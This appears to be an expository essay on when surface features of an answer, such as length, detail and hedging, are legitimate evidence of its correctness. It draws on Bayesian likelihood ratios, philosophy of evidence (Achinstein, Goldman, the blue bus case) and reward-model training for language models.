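# When surface features of an answer are legitimate evidence that it is correct

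## Judging an answer one cannot check

People often have to accept or reject an answer they cannot check. Patients do this with diagnoses, jurors with expert testimony, and companies that train language models with many of the models' outputs. They can still observe the answer's surface features, such as its length, detail and fluency, and where the word "probably" appears. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all asked whether these features are legitimate evidence that an answer is correct.

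Suppose an office manager asks two contractors whether copying the data folder of the firm's database every night, while the database is running, is good enough as a backup. The first says yes, because the folder holds everything. The second writes four paragraphs. She explains that an ordinary copy takes several minutes, and if staff enter orders during that time, the files copied first may no longer agree with the files copied last, so the backup may well fail when the firm needs it. The copy would be safe if the firm stopped the database first or used a storage system that can freeze the whole folder at one instant, though she would have to look up whether the firm has one. The manager can't test any of this, but she trusts the second contractor, who is right, because the second reply is longer and more careful.

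The manager's verdict was correct, but that does little to show that she judged well, because she might have reached the same verdict if the second contractor's four paragraphs had been plausible but wrong. Still, people who know how databases behave do tend to write replies like the second one, so she would have lost information by ignoring its length and caution. Whether she judged well or was lucky depends on why the reply was long and cautious, how often wrong replies share those features, and what other evidence she had.

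Length and caution are *surface features*, traits of an answer that a reader can observe without assessing its content. A reader has to read a hedge to notice it, but doesn't need to know anything about databases. The manager is an *overseer*, the person or program that must judge an answer it cannot fully check. If she was right to rely on length, it gave her *indirect evidence*, which is evidence that someone produced the answer competently rather than evidence about databases.

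Indirect evidence is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a trained meteorologist who studies the weather data and concludes that it will rain tomorrow. Someone who lacks the data, or could not interpret them, is right to become more confident of rain on learning her conclusion, which serves as a proxy for the data. The office manager's evidence is even less direct, because she has two conflicting expert conclusions and is choosing between them by how the experts wrote them up.

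The same entry distinguishes two senses of "evidence". Koplik spots, small spots that appear in measles, were a reliable sign of the disease long before any doctor knew it. The entry calls this indicator evidence. Normative evidence is the kind that justifies a belief. A person who sees the spots but has never heard of the connection lacks normative evidence, and would be unreasonable to suspect measles because of them. So even if long replies from contractors are right more often, a reply's length doesn't make the manager's verdict more reasonable unless she has some reason to think they are, such as years of dealing with contractors.

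She could also lose that reason to trust the second contractor. Suppose she learns that the second contractor charges by the word. The length of the answer would then no longer be evidence of competence, even though she has learned nothing new about backups. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater. If a third contractor reported that folder copies restore perfectly well, that would be a rebutting defeater, because the report is evidence about the backup question itself.

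"May well fail" is useful to the manager only if this contractor's stated confidence matches how often they are right, a property called *calibration*. A forecaster who says "70 per cent" on a hundred occasions and is right on about seventy of them is well calibrated at that level. Because calibration is measured over many answers, the manager cannot judge it from a single reply.

### When the overseer is a program

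Developers of language models commonly use a *reward model* as the overseer. This is usually a language model adapted to give an answer a single numerical score. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one, until the preferred answers tend to score higher. They then train a second model to produce whatever answers score well.

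The usual training rule goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that a judge will prefer $y_A$ to $y_B$ is

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers affects the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102, so a single score does not measure how good an answer is. The reward model computes each score in one pass over the text, so it cannot run code or look anything up.

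For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear predictor (in effect a weighted sum) on top of the last layer of an existing language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trains the result on human preference pairs. One pass through the data worked better than longer training schedules. The paper accurately describes the score as a proxy for the quality of a response.

A reward model is in the office manager's position because its training signal contains so little information. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the label on each pair of answers records which one the labeller preferred, but not which qualities decided the choice or how much each counted. If labellers relied on length, the model cannot learn from the label that they should not have. They may also rely on worse things than length. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns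 that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

### Three ways for a feature to go with correctness

Suppose that, across many answers, the longer ones are right more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes a principle proposed by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach: if two events are correlated, then one causes the other, or some earlier event causes both. The entry also discusses correlations that seem to be exceptions. Applied to surface features, the principle gives three possibilities: the feature causes the answer to be correct, the answer's correctness causes the feature, or something earlier causes both.

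Sometimes what makes an answer correct also produces the surface feature. The correct answer about the backup includes conditions (it is safe if the database is stopped or if the storage can freeze the folder), so it takes longer to state than the wrong answer, which fits on one line. Length is then a *symptom* of correctness, as a rash is a symptom of an infection.

In other cases the author's competence produces both the surface feature and the correct answer. An experienced administrator gets backup questions right and also, from training or habit, writes her answers out in full, but writing them out does not make them right. The standard example is a barometer, whose mercury falls before a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. If the pressure drops while the barometer is stuck, the storm is just as likely. Likewise, an administrator who answers in one line because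 she is boarding a train is no less likely to be right than she would have been at her desk.

Finally, a feature may be a *mere correlate* of correctness, meaning that the two go together statistically but have no explanatory link in the case at hand. In an example that the entry takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both been rising for centuries, so in years when one is high the other tends to be high too. A help forum could easily produce the same pattern if its answers grew longer over ten years because the site lifted a character limit, and more accurate because the software's manual improved. Long answers would be right more often across the whole archive, but length might be no evidence of which of two answers from the same week is correct.

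Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between symptoms and mere correlates. On Peter Achinstein's account, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* summarises, a probable common explanation is enough of a link, and that would count the administrator's habit of thoroughness as a symptom. Either way, an overseer usually has at best a rough sense of how often long answers turn out right, and that frequency could be the same under all three arrangements.

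### How much a feature is worth

For an overseer who knows nothing else about an answer, two frequencies fix how far a feature should move her: how often it appears in correct answers, and how often it appears in incorrect ones. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. The rule for using it is Bayes' theorem, which takes its simplest form in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. With $C$ for "the answer is correct" and $F$ for "the answer has the feature",

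$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(\neg C \mid F)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid \neg C)}.$$

The odds that an answer is correct after seeing the feature are the odds before seeing it times the likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same ratio for diagnostic tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a test, this ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

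Now some invented but convenient numbers. Let 60 per cent of answers be correct, and let thorough detail appear in 80 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. Out of a hundred answers:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough detail | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| No thorough detail | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.40 = 2. The odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and double to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The table gives the same result, since 48 of the 64 detailed answers are correct. The feature therefore raises the overseer's probability that an answer is correct from 0.60 to 0.75, but a quarter of the detailed answers she accepts are still wrong.

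The absence of detail is stronger evidence here than its presence. Detail is missing from 20 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of one third, so its absence lowers the odds that an answer is correct from 1.5 to 0.5, and the probability from 0.60 to 0.33.

A feature such as detail may be only moderately informative about a single answer, but it can be quite informative for someone like the office manager, who is choosing between a detailed answer and a bare one. Suppose two authors write independently, their answers come from this same population, and exactly one of them is right. If the detailed answer is correct, the probability that it has detail and the other doesn't is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the bare answer is correct, that probability is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The odds are therefore 6 to 1 in favour of the detailed answer, which is a probability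 of about 0.86.

A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee that an answer is probably correct, however, because the starting odds matter as much. Reiss, in *What's Wrong With Our Theories of Evidence?* (2014), describes a medical test that never misses the disease and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of healthy patients. Its likelihood ratio is 20, ten times that of the detail in the table. If one person in a thousand has the disease, a positive result raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Reiss uses the example to distinguish *support*, a fact that counts in favour of a hypothesis, from *warrant*, a good reason to infer it. The positive result supports the diagnosis but is far from warranting it. Likewise, on questions so hard that only 5 per cent of answers are correct, thorough detail with a ratio of 2 would raise the probability to just under 10 per cent. An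 overseer who accepted detailed answers to such questions would be wrong about nine times in ten.

A stricter standard would not accept the detail as evidence even at 75 per cent. The philosopher Deborah Mayo counts a result as evidence for a hypothesis only if it comes from a severe test, one that would very probably have given a less fitting result if the hypothesis were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that comes out negative for 99 per cent of healthy patients. Only 60 per cent of the incorrect answers in the table lack detail, so looking for detail is hardly a severe test. An overseer who has to decide today will probably side with Bayes and use the 75 per cent figure, but Mayo's requirement draws attention to the sixteen wrong answers that look thorough.

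Those sixteen also make the calculation fragile. The 80 and the 40 describe one body of answers from one set of authors. If the authors learn that detail wins approval, or a developer trains a model on a score that rises with detail, the 40 can increase while the overseer keeps multiplying by 2.

### When the content makes the feature redundant

So far the overseer has known nothing about the answer except whether it has the feature. Most overseers know a little more, and some know a great deal.

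Go back to the barometer. Someone who has only the mercury to go by should take its fall as a sign of a storm. Someone who already knows that the atmospheric pressure has dropped learns nothing further from the mercury, because the mercury was informative only through the pressure. In Reichenbach's vocabulary the pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm. For answers, content can play the part of the pressure. If a feature's only link to correctness runs through the content, then

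$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{content, feature}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{content}).$$

A database administrator who understands every step in both replies should therefore ignore their length, because she knows whether files change during a copy. If the short reply had been right, the other reply's four paragraphs should not have swayed her.

The office manager cannot assess the content of the reply, so she has no evidence that would make its length redundant, and she may use the full likelihood ratio if she has grounds for it. Suppose another overseer can partly check the reply, say by comparing one claim with the software's manual, and that 90 per cent of correct answers pass this check and 30 per cent of incorrect ones do. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds from the table's 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. If the reply also has thorough detail, and if detail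 and the check are independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones, she may multiply by 2 as well, which gives odds of 9 and a probability of 0.90. A surface feature still adds evidence after a partial assessment, but it adds less as the assessment improves.

The condition about independence is easy to break. Her check may simply be whether the reply mentions specific circumstances, such as a stopped database. Thorough replies nearly always do, so passing the check is then nearly the same fact as showing detail, and an overseer who multiplies by 3 and then by 2 has counted it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evidence raises a similar worry about a second meteorologist, who has read the data herself and then hears that her colleague, using the same data, also expects rain. It is disputed whether she should count the colleague's opinion as additional evidence.

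An answer's content screens off a surface feature completely, so that the feature adds no further evidence, only when the page contains everything relevant that the author knew. Often the page leaves something out, and a surface feature can reflect what is missing. When the second contractor says she would have to look something up, she may be drawing on a past failure that she never describes, so even a reader who follows every stated step can learn something from the hedge.

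### A true verdict by the wrong route

Favourable numbers do not by themselves make a verdict good, because the overseer may not have based it on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has excellent evidence for a claim but believes it only because he likes how it sounds. His belief fits his evidence but is not based on it, so the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman would deny that it is well-founded. Similarly, the office manager might know from experience that careful contractors are usually right, but have picked the longer reply because long replies make her feel looked after.

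Even when a verdict depends on a feature of the answer, and that feature depends on the author's knowledge, the verdict may not amount to knowledge. Philosophers use the term *deviant causal chain* for a causal route that links the right start to the right end too accidentally to count as knowing something or acting for a reason. Suppose the second contractor knew the answer so well that the question bored her, so she wrote one correct line and pasted three paragraphs from an unrelated manual beneath it. The manager, who cannot tell the difference, takes the length for thoroughness and judges the answer correct. The contractor's knowledge caused the length, and the length caused the true verdict, but the connection is too accidental for the manager to know that the answer is correct.

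## Yellow skin and the blue bus: symptoms and mere correlates

In "Concepts of Evidence" (1978), the philosopher Peter Achinstein describes a man whose skin has turned yellow. His doctor suspects jaundice, but tests show that the man doesn't have it. The colour comes from a dye he has been working with. Was his yellow skin ever evidence of jaundice? If the office manager accepted the longer reply about backups and it turned out to be wrong, she would face the same question about its length.

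Achinstein's answer is that "evidence" has four meanings. Huang (2019), in *A Tool-Based View of Theories of Evidence*, sets out the definitions. Let $E$ be the evidence, $H$ the hypothesis and $B$ the background information. Then $E$ is *potential evidence* for $H$ when $E$ and $B$ are true, $E$ does not entail $H$, and

$$P(\text{there is an explanatory connection between } H \text{ and } E \mid E \,\&\, B) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

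If most people with yellow skin have it because of jaundice, the man's skin meets this condition. It still does after the tests, provided $B$ stays the same, because a false hypothesis can have potential evidence. His skin no longer meets the condition once $B$ includes the dye.

*Veridical evidence* is potential evidence for which $H$ is true and the explanatory connection really exists. The man's yellow skin was not veridical evidence of jaundice, because he didn't have jaundice. Even if he had had a case too mild to show, his skin would not have been veridical evidence, because the dye would still have caused the yellow color. A doctor who diagnosed jaundice from his skin in that case would have been correct, but for the wrong reason.

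The other two concepts depend on what people know or believe. $E$ is *epistemic-situation evidence* for $H$ if anyone with the same information would be justified in believing that $E$ is veridical evidence for $H$. The doctor had this kind of evidence until the test results came back. If a person or community believes that $E$ is veridical evidence for $H$, with or without justification, then $E$ is their *subjective evidence* for $H$.

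Achinstein thought that scientists want veridical evidence. According to *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science* (Newman, 2012), the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that this was like telling scientists to believe the truth without telling them how to recognise it. Achinstein replied that he was defining evidence, and that how to recognise it was a separate question. Newman finds it premature to say that scientists prefer one concept of evidence to the other. An overseer can use both. While she is deciding, she can only ask what someone with her information would be justified in believing. If she later reviews her verdicts, she can ask whether the detail in each answer really came from what made the answer right.

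Potential and veridical evidence don't depend on anyone's knowledge, so both are indicator evidence, like Koplik spots. Achinstein compares veridical evidence to a rash that no medical expert has yet connected with a disease, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*.

### What has to explain what

Huang lists three forms the explanatory connection can take. $H$ may explain $E$, as smoking causing lung cancer would explain why smoking and lung cancer go together. $E$ may explain $H$, as the absence of a heartbeat explains why a man is dead. Or something else may explain both, as when a coin has landed heads a hundred times running and a strong bias in the coin explains both the hundred heads and the next one.

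Surface features of an answer can be connected to its correctness in any of these ways. The correct value of $2^{100}$ has 31 digits, so if a student's answer is correct, that explains its length. The hedge in "may well fail" helps explain why the second contractor's reply is correct. Folder copies taken on a quiet night may restore without trouble, so her reply would have been false if she had written "will fail". More often, the author's competence explains both the surface feature and the correctness, as it did for the experienced administrator.

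Achinstein's threshold is harder to meet than it looks. An explanatory connection between $H$ and $E$ can exist only if $H$ is true, so, writing $X$ for the connection,

$$P(X \mid E \,\&\, B) = P(X \mid H \,\&\, E \,\&\, B) \times P(H \mid E \,\&\, B).$$

Potential evidence must therefore make $H$ more probable than not, by some margin. In the invented table of a hundred answers, 64 were thoroughly detailed, and 48 of those were correct. For detail to be potential evidence of correctness, the connection must exist in more than 32 of the 64. If the author's knowledge explains the detail in 40 of the correct answers, the probability of a connection is 40/64, or about 0.63, and the condition holds. But if knowledge explains the detail in only 24 of them, and the other 24 are detailed only because a help forum happened to lift its character limit in the year the software's manual improved, the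 probability is 24/64, or about 0.38. Detail would then not be evidence in Achinstein's sense, even though three-quarters of the detailed answers would still be correct.

This depends on what counts as a correct explanation. In the best-known account, Carl Hempel's, a scientific explanation is a deduction from true premises that include a law of nature. Achinstein rejected this account, and an example in Huang shows a problem with it. A man drank water every day, everyone who drinks water every day dies before the age of 150, and so the man died before he was 150. The deduction is sound, but drinking water doesn't explain his death.

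Achinstein asks instead whether a sentence such as "the reason that the car broke down is that the battery was faulty" is true. The sentence can be false even if the battery was faulty, because the car may have broken down for some other reason. Likewise, the overseer needs the reply to be detailed *because* its author worked the problem through. It isn't enough for both to be true, since an editor may have added the detail afterwards.

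Newman complains that this leaves the idea of a correct explanation almost undefined, and Huang observes that Achinstein gives no conditions for when a "the reason is" sentence is true. Achinstein's requirement of an explanatory connection also fails to exclude the bored contractor who wrote one correct line and pasted three paragraphs from an unrelated manual. Her knowledge explains why her answer was right and, because it made her bored, why it was long.

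### What produces the detail

Jaundice turns skin yellow because a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the body. Correctness has no comparable effect on an answer. An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and that match can't make anyone write a longer reply. How, then, can detail be a symptom of correctness?

Suppose the second contractor once saw a restore fail because files had changed during the copy, and learned from it how such failures happen. Years later, that knowledge led her to give the right answer and to list the conditions under which it holds. The detail and the correctness of her reply both came from what she knew, and neither produced the other. Detail is therefore directly a symptom of knowledge, and a symptom of correctness only because knowledge tends to produce correct answers. Similarly, the student's answer had 31 digits because the student got it by repeated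 doubling, and it would still have had 31 digits if the last one had been wrong.

So an overseer who relies on detail assumes that it came from real working and that this kind of working leads to right answers. The first assumption can be false if, for example, the author padded the answer. The second can be false even when the working is genuine. A sincere astrologer can fill ten pages with carefully calculated planetary positions before forecasting a client's divorce. The pages are a symptom of hard work, but that work doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

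The source of a feature may affect how an overseer should update on it. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that standard Bayesian updating is too rigid when learning that a statement is true also changes people's minds about what makes it true. Suppose that three quarters of detailed replies owe their detail to working, and nine in ten of those are correct. The rest owe it to padding, and three in ten of those are correct. Overall, 75 per cent of detailed replies are correct, as in the table. Now a colleague tells the manager that the second contractor's reply was very detailed, in a tone that makes the manager think padding is as likely as working. Her probability that the reply is correct should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as before she knew it had any detail.

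A defender of the standard rule could answer that the manager learned two things, the detail and the colleague's tone, and should update on both, which would give the same figure. But overseers often can't say what made them suspect padding. In those cases it is more natural to say that they learned the fact in a particular way than that they learned a second fact.

### Anything that raises the probability

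Many philosophers think Achinstein demands too much. On the *positive relevance* view, $E$ is evidence for $H$ whenever $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. *In Defense of Positive Relevance* (Kenna, 2011) calls this the standard account in Bayesian confirmation theory. The view sets no threshold and requires no explanation. If long answers in the forum's archive are right more often, length is evidence of correctness for anyone who knows only that an answer came from the archive, whatever made it long.

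Logins, in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*, recounts Achinstein's best-known objection to the positive relevance view. A lottery sells 1,000 tickets, of which John buys 100 and Bill buys one. Someone destroys all the other tickets before the draw, which goes ahead with the remaining 101. Bill's chance of winning rises almost tenfold, from 1/1000 to 1/101, so on the positive relevance view the destruction of the tickets is evidence that Bill won. Achinstein finds this absurd because John now holds 100 of the 101 tickets, so if the destruction is evidence of anything, it is evidence that John won. Two principles support his reaction. Evidence for a claim must be a good reason to believe it, and a good reason to believe one claim can't also be a good reason to believe an incompatible one.

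An answer to a very hard question can be in Bill's position. Thorough detail may nearly double the probability that the answer is right and still leave it very probably wrong. Achinstein would say that the detail isn't evidence that the answer is correct.

The usual reply is that "evidence" is ambiguous. Incremental evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, and absolute evidence raises it past some high threshold. Logins gives the example of a negative home pregnancy test, which makes it more likely that the woman isn't pregnant but doesn't settle the matter, because these tests miss many pregnancies. On this view, the destruction of the tickets would also be incremental but not absolute evidence that Bill won, and positive relevance was only meant to explain incremental evidence.

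Logins doesn't accept this reply. He thinks Achinstein is probably right about what people mean by "evidence that". He defends the comparative claim that if $E$ raises the probability of $H$, then $H$ is *more* supported with $E$ than without it. A hypothesis can be more supported than it was without being supported, just as a child can be taller than she was last year without being tall. The comparative claim may be enough for the office manager, because she has to choose one of two replies, but someone who has to accept or reject a single answer needs more.

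Achinstein also argued that something can be evidence without raising a probability. In one of his cases, two newspapers report that the same man holds nearly all the tickets in a lottery. The second report adds nothing to the probability that he will win, yet Achinstein counts it as evidence. Roush, in *Positive Relevance Defended*, replies that the supposed evidence is redundant with information we already have. Her point applies well to surface features. Once the manager has taken account of a reply's length, she gains nothing by also counting its paragraphs.

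Other critics deny that evidence has to be a good reason to believe anything. In *Veridical and Misleading Evidence*, Bandyopadhyay, Brittan and Taper (2016) count data as evidence for one hypothesis against another if the data are more probable on the first than on the second. They imagine a tuberculosis test that gives the right result for 99.9 per cent of people with the disease and 99.9 per cent of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 999. But if only 93 people in a million have tuberculosis, a positive result raises a patient's probability of having it to just 8.5 per cent. They would still call the result very strong evidence of tuberculosis, and misleading evidence if the patient turned out to be healthy. They could likewise say that the dyed man's skin was evidence of jaundice, and that it misled his doctor even though the doctor read it correctly.

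Strong evidence of this kind can't mislead often. A feature with a likelihood ratio of $k$ appears in at most $1/k$ of incorrect answers, because it can appear in at most all of the correct ones. For the tuberculosis test, the limit is about one in a thousand. Detail, with a ratio of 2, could appear in up to half of incorrect answers, and in the table it appears in 40 per cent of them.

Reiss takes a position between these. His distinction between support and warrant resembles the one between incremental and absolute evidence, but he doesn't think that raising a hypothesis's probability is enough even for support. The substance aflatoxin couldn't cause liver cancer if it didn't exist, so its existence raises the probability that it causes liver cancer, but no scientist would cite its existence as a sign that it does. Similarly, a contractor can't give the right answer without replying, so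 the fact that she replied raises the probability that she answered correctly, but it isn't a sign that she did.

Reiss also doesn't think that a threshold turns support into warrant. He takes a hypothesis that one thing causes another, with a starting probability of 0.5, and supposes that the two would be correlated with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis were true and 0.3 if it were false. Finding the correlation raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.75. Reiss still denies that the correlation alone is a good reason to infer the cause, since selection bias, for example, could have produced it. The overseer in the table also reached 0.75, and she too has to rule out an alternative, that the author is padding. For Reiss, detail can support both the hypothesis that the author knows the subject and the rival hypothesis that the author is padding. Achinstein can't allow that, because the two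 hypotheses can't both have a probability above one half. Reiss's view seems closer to how a careful overseer would proceed, by noting what the detail might be a sign of and then looking for evidence that distinguishes the possibilities.

### The blue bus

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about mere correlates for decades using an example about a bus. A bus forces a woman's car off the road at night, and she can't say whose bus it was. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the buses in town, so she sues it, with that figure as her only evidence. A civil claim has to be more likely than not to be true, and 80 per cent is well over half, but most people feel that the company shouldn't have to pay. The example goes back to *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the highest court of Massachusetts held that mathematical chances favouring the claim were not enough.

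The case is puzzling because people feel differently about a witness. Suppose two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who identifies buses correctly 80 per cent of the time says that this one was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is again 80 per cent, but a verdict against the blue bus company no longer seems outrageous.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), explained the difference by causation. If the witness is right, the bus's color caused her to say it was blue. The company's market share would have been the same whoever had hit the woman, so a court that relied on it might reach the right verdict, but only by luck. Running more buses does cause a company to have more accidents, which explains why Blue has most of the town's bus accidents over a year, but it doesn't link the company's market share to this accident.

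Thomson's demand for a causal link resembles Achinstein's demand for an explanatory connection, and it gives the results we would want in the earlier examples. The administrator's experience caused her reply to be both detailed and correct. In the forum, the character limit and the improved manual were causally unrelated.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012), appeal to counterfactuals instead. A belief is *sensitive* if the believer would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, and the court would not have believed that it was Blue's. The market-share figure would have been the same, so a belief based on it is not sensitive. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its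 own sake. If courts punished people on the strength of statistics about a group, a member of the group would face punishment whether or not he had broken the law, so the threat of punishment would give him less reason to obey it. Similarly, if a firm paid contractors for every reply over a certain length, a contractor would be paid whether or not her reply was right, so she would have little reason to check it.

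However, sensitivity is too strict a standard for accepting answers. Suppose the second contractor knows databases well and her reply is correct. If it had been wrong, the most likely reason might have been that the software's makers had changed something last month and she hadn't heard. She would still have written the same four paragraphs, so the manager's belief is not sensitive, even though the detail came from the knowledge that made her answer right.

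Martin Smith's proposal handles this case better. In *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), he says that evidence gives a claim *normic support* if the evidence being present and the claim false would need more explanation than the evidence being present and the claim true. If the bus turned out not to be Blue's, nobody would ask why, since one bus in five belongs to someone else. If the witness turned out to be wrong, people would want to know whether the light was bad or she was lying. An experienced contractor's careful reply is more like the witness's statement. If it turned out to be wrong, the manager would ask why, and she would expect an answer such as "the software changed last month". A wrong answer that was long only because the forum had lifted its character limit would need no such explanation.

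Normic support can't replace the frequencies. Each of the sixteen wrong detailed answers in the table may have a good explanation, such as that its author misread the manual or confused two versions of the software. But these explanations don't reduce the number of wrong answers, and an overseer who accepts every detailed answer will still be wrong a quarter of the time.

### Betting and blaming

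One response to the blue bus case is that statistics are good enough for betting but not for blame. If you had to bet on which company's bus it was, it would be sensible to bet on Blue. Lara Buchak, in "Belief, Credence, and Norms" (2014), describes someone who leaves a phone in a room with a man and a woman and comes back to find it stolen. Even if men are ten times as likely to steal phones, that alone doesn't entitle the owner to blame the man. Buchak argues that blame requires a belief that someone is guilty, and that a high probability based on such statistics is not enough for that belief.

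Accepting an answer is usually more like betting. The office manager has to decide what to do about her backups, and she accuses nobody by following the second contractor's advice. If long replies from contractors really are right more often, and she knows nothing else relevant, it would be unreasonable to ignore that figure because it lacks a causal link to this particular reply.

She still has reason to care about the link, because a frequency helps her only if it holds for the reply in front of her. Blue may run 80 per cent of the town's buses but hardly any on the street where the accident happened. If detail comes from knowledge, she has some reason to expect the frequency to hold for new authors and new questions, since people who know their subject will probably still be able to say more about it. She has no such reason if detail comes from a character limit, as in the forum. The explanatory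 connection is therefore part of her grounds for thinking that the odds are good in this case, rather than a separate requirement on top of good odds.

Rejecting an answer is sometimes close to blaming its author. Suppose a firm pays only for accepted answers, and its overseer accepts every detailed answer and rejects the rest. Of the 60 correct answers in the table, 12 lack detail, so their authors go unpaid. They are in the same position as the Blue Bus Company, which would have to pay for every accident with an unidentified bus, including the 20% that other companies caused. The overseer's policy may work well on average, but an author whose short answer is correct can fairly complain. Telling her that most short answers are wrong doesn't address her complaint, and the overseer owes it to her to check the answer itself or her record.

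### Symptom and criterion

So far correctness has been the only thing at stake, but people who judge answers often want them to be good in other ways too, and detail may be one of those ways. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew the distinction that is useful here in *The Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933 and 1934. Suppose doctors define angina, by which he meant a throat infection, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. Then finding the bacillus in a patient's blood is a *criterion* of angina, because it is part of what the word means. An inflamed throat is only a symptom, something that experience has taught doctors to expect along with the bacillus. (Wittgenstein's "symptom" is broader than the one used so far, since it covers anything that experience shows to coincide with the criterion, mere correlates included.)

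If someone asks why a folder copy may fail, a reply that gives no reasons doesn't answer the question, so some detail is a criterion of having answered it. But detail is only a symptom of having answered it correctly. The second contractor could have given an equally detailed but false explanation, saying that the database locks every file while the copy runs.

Wittgenstein added that in practice doctors often couldn't say which phenomenon is the criterion and which the symptom. People who compare answers can be equally unsure whether they preferred the fuller one because they liked the detail for itself or because they took it as a sign that the author knew the subject. An examiner can make the difference explicit by giving six marks out of ten for showing the working and four for the result. A student with full working and the wrong result then gets six, which is fair, but the six is not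 a probability that the result is right.

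## Lava put back by hand: a true verdict from a planted sign

Achinstein's requirement of an explanatory connection didn't exclude the bored contractor's padded reply. A volcano example published eleven years before his paper helps explain what is wrong with trusting that reply.

In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Goldman (1967) imagines a man who notices solidified lava in various parts of the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted many centuries ago. The mountain did erupt, but someone then removed all the lava. A century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava in the appropriate places to make it look as if there had been a volcano. The finder's belief is true, and eruptions do leave lava behind, but Goldman denies that the finder knows the mountain erupted.

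The new lava is a *planted feature*, one that somebody put there to produce a certain verdict, whether or not the verdict is true. Goldman stipulates that the finder's inference is highly warranted, and if the finder had found the original lava, he would have reasoned the same way and would have known. The two cases differ only in what happened to the lava before he arrived.

### A chain from the fact to the belief

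Goldman was responding to Edmund Gettier, who had argued in 1963 that a true belief can rest on good evidence and still not be knowledge. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true because of where Brown is, which had nothing to do with why Smith believed it. Goldman proposed that a person knows an empirical fact only if a suitable causal chain connects the fact with the belief.

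A belief can be knowledge even if the fact believed didn't cause it. Suppose a man says on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, his friend believes him, and he goes. Monday's trip can't have caused Sunday's belief, but the man's intention caused both, so the friend could know about the trip in advance. Suppose instead that the man changed his mind, and kidnappers then forced him downtown at gunpoint. The friend's belief would still be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge, because the intention that led to it didn't lead to the trip.

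Verdicts based on detail usually need a common cause of this kind, such as the second contractor's knowledge of databases. The kidnapping has a counterpart too. Suppose she had worked through the backup problem in four paragraphs, lost confidence in her reasoning, and tossed a coin to choose yes or no. If the coin gave the right answer, the detail would be genuine and the reply correct, but her working wouldn't have made the reply correct.

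An unbroken causal chain isn't enough for knowledge either. In an example of Goldman's, a reporter files an accurate story, but his newspaper misprints it with an added "not". A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes the truth. The event caused his belief, through the reporter and the paper, but he wrongly thinks that the paper printed what the reporter wrote. Goldman therefore adds that someone who knows by inference must correctly reconstruct the important links in the chain, and that each inference must have strong support. The case of the bored contractor then doesn't count as knowledge, because the manager wrongly supposes that the contractor's knowledge made her thorough.

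Goldman admits that it is hard to say in general which links are important. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, objects that if people had to reconstruct every detail, nobody would know anything by inference, but if any connection at all would do, everyone with a true belief would know. Harman's own rule is that reasoning can't give knowledge if it depends on a false conclusion along the way. The finder of the planted lava relies on the false conclusion that an eruption left it there, and the manager relies on the false conclusion that the contractor wrote at length because she had thought the problem through.

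Harman also doubts that knowledge always needs a causal connection. In his example, Omar falls down drunk in the street and dies of an unrelated heart attack. An hour later a "mad fiend" cuts off his head. A passer-by who sees this knows that Omar is dead, although neither the death nor the beheading caused the other. The passer-by doesn't need to know how Omar died, because no one survives beheading. The manager does need to consider where a reply's length came from, because many long replies are wrong.

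### The climber who lost his grip

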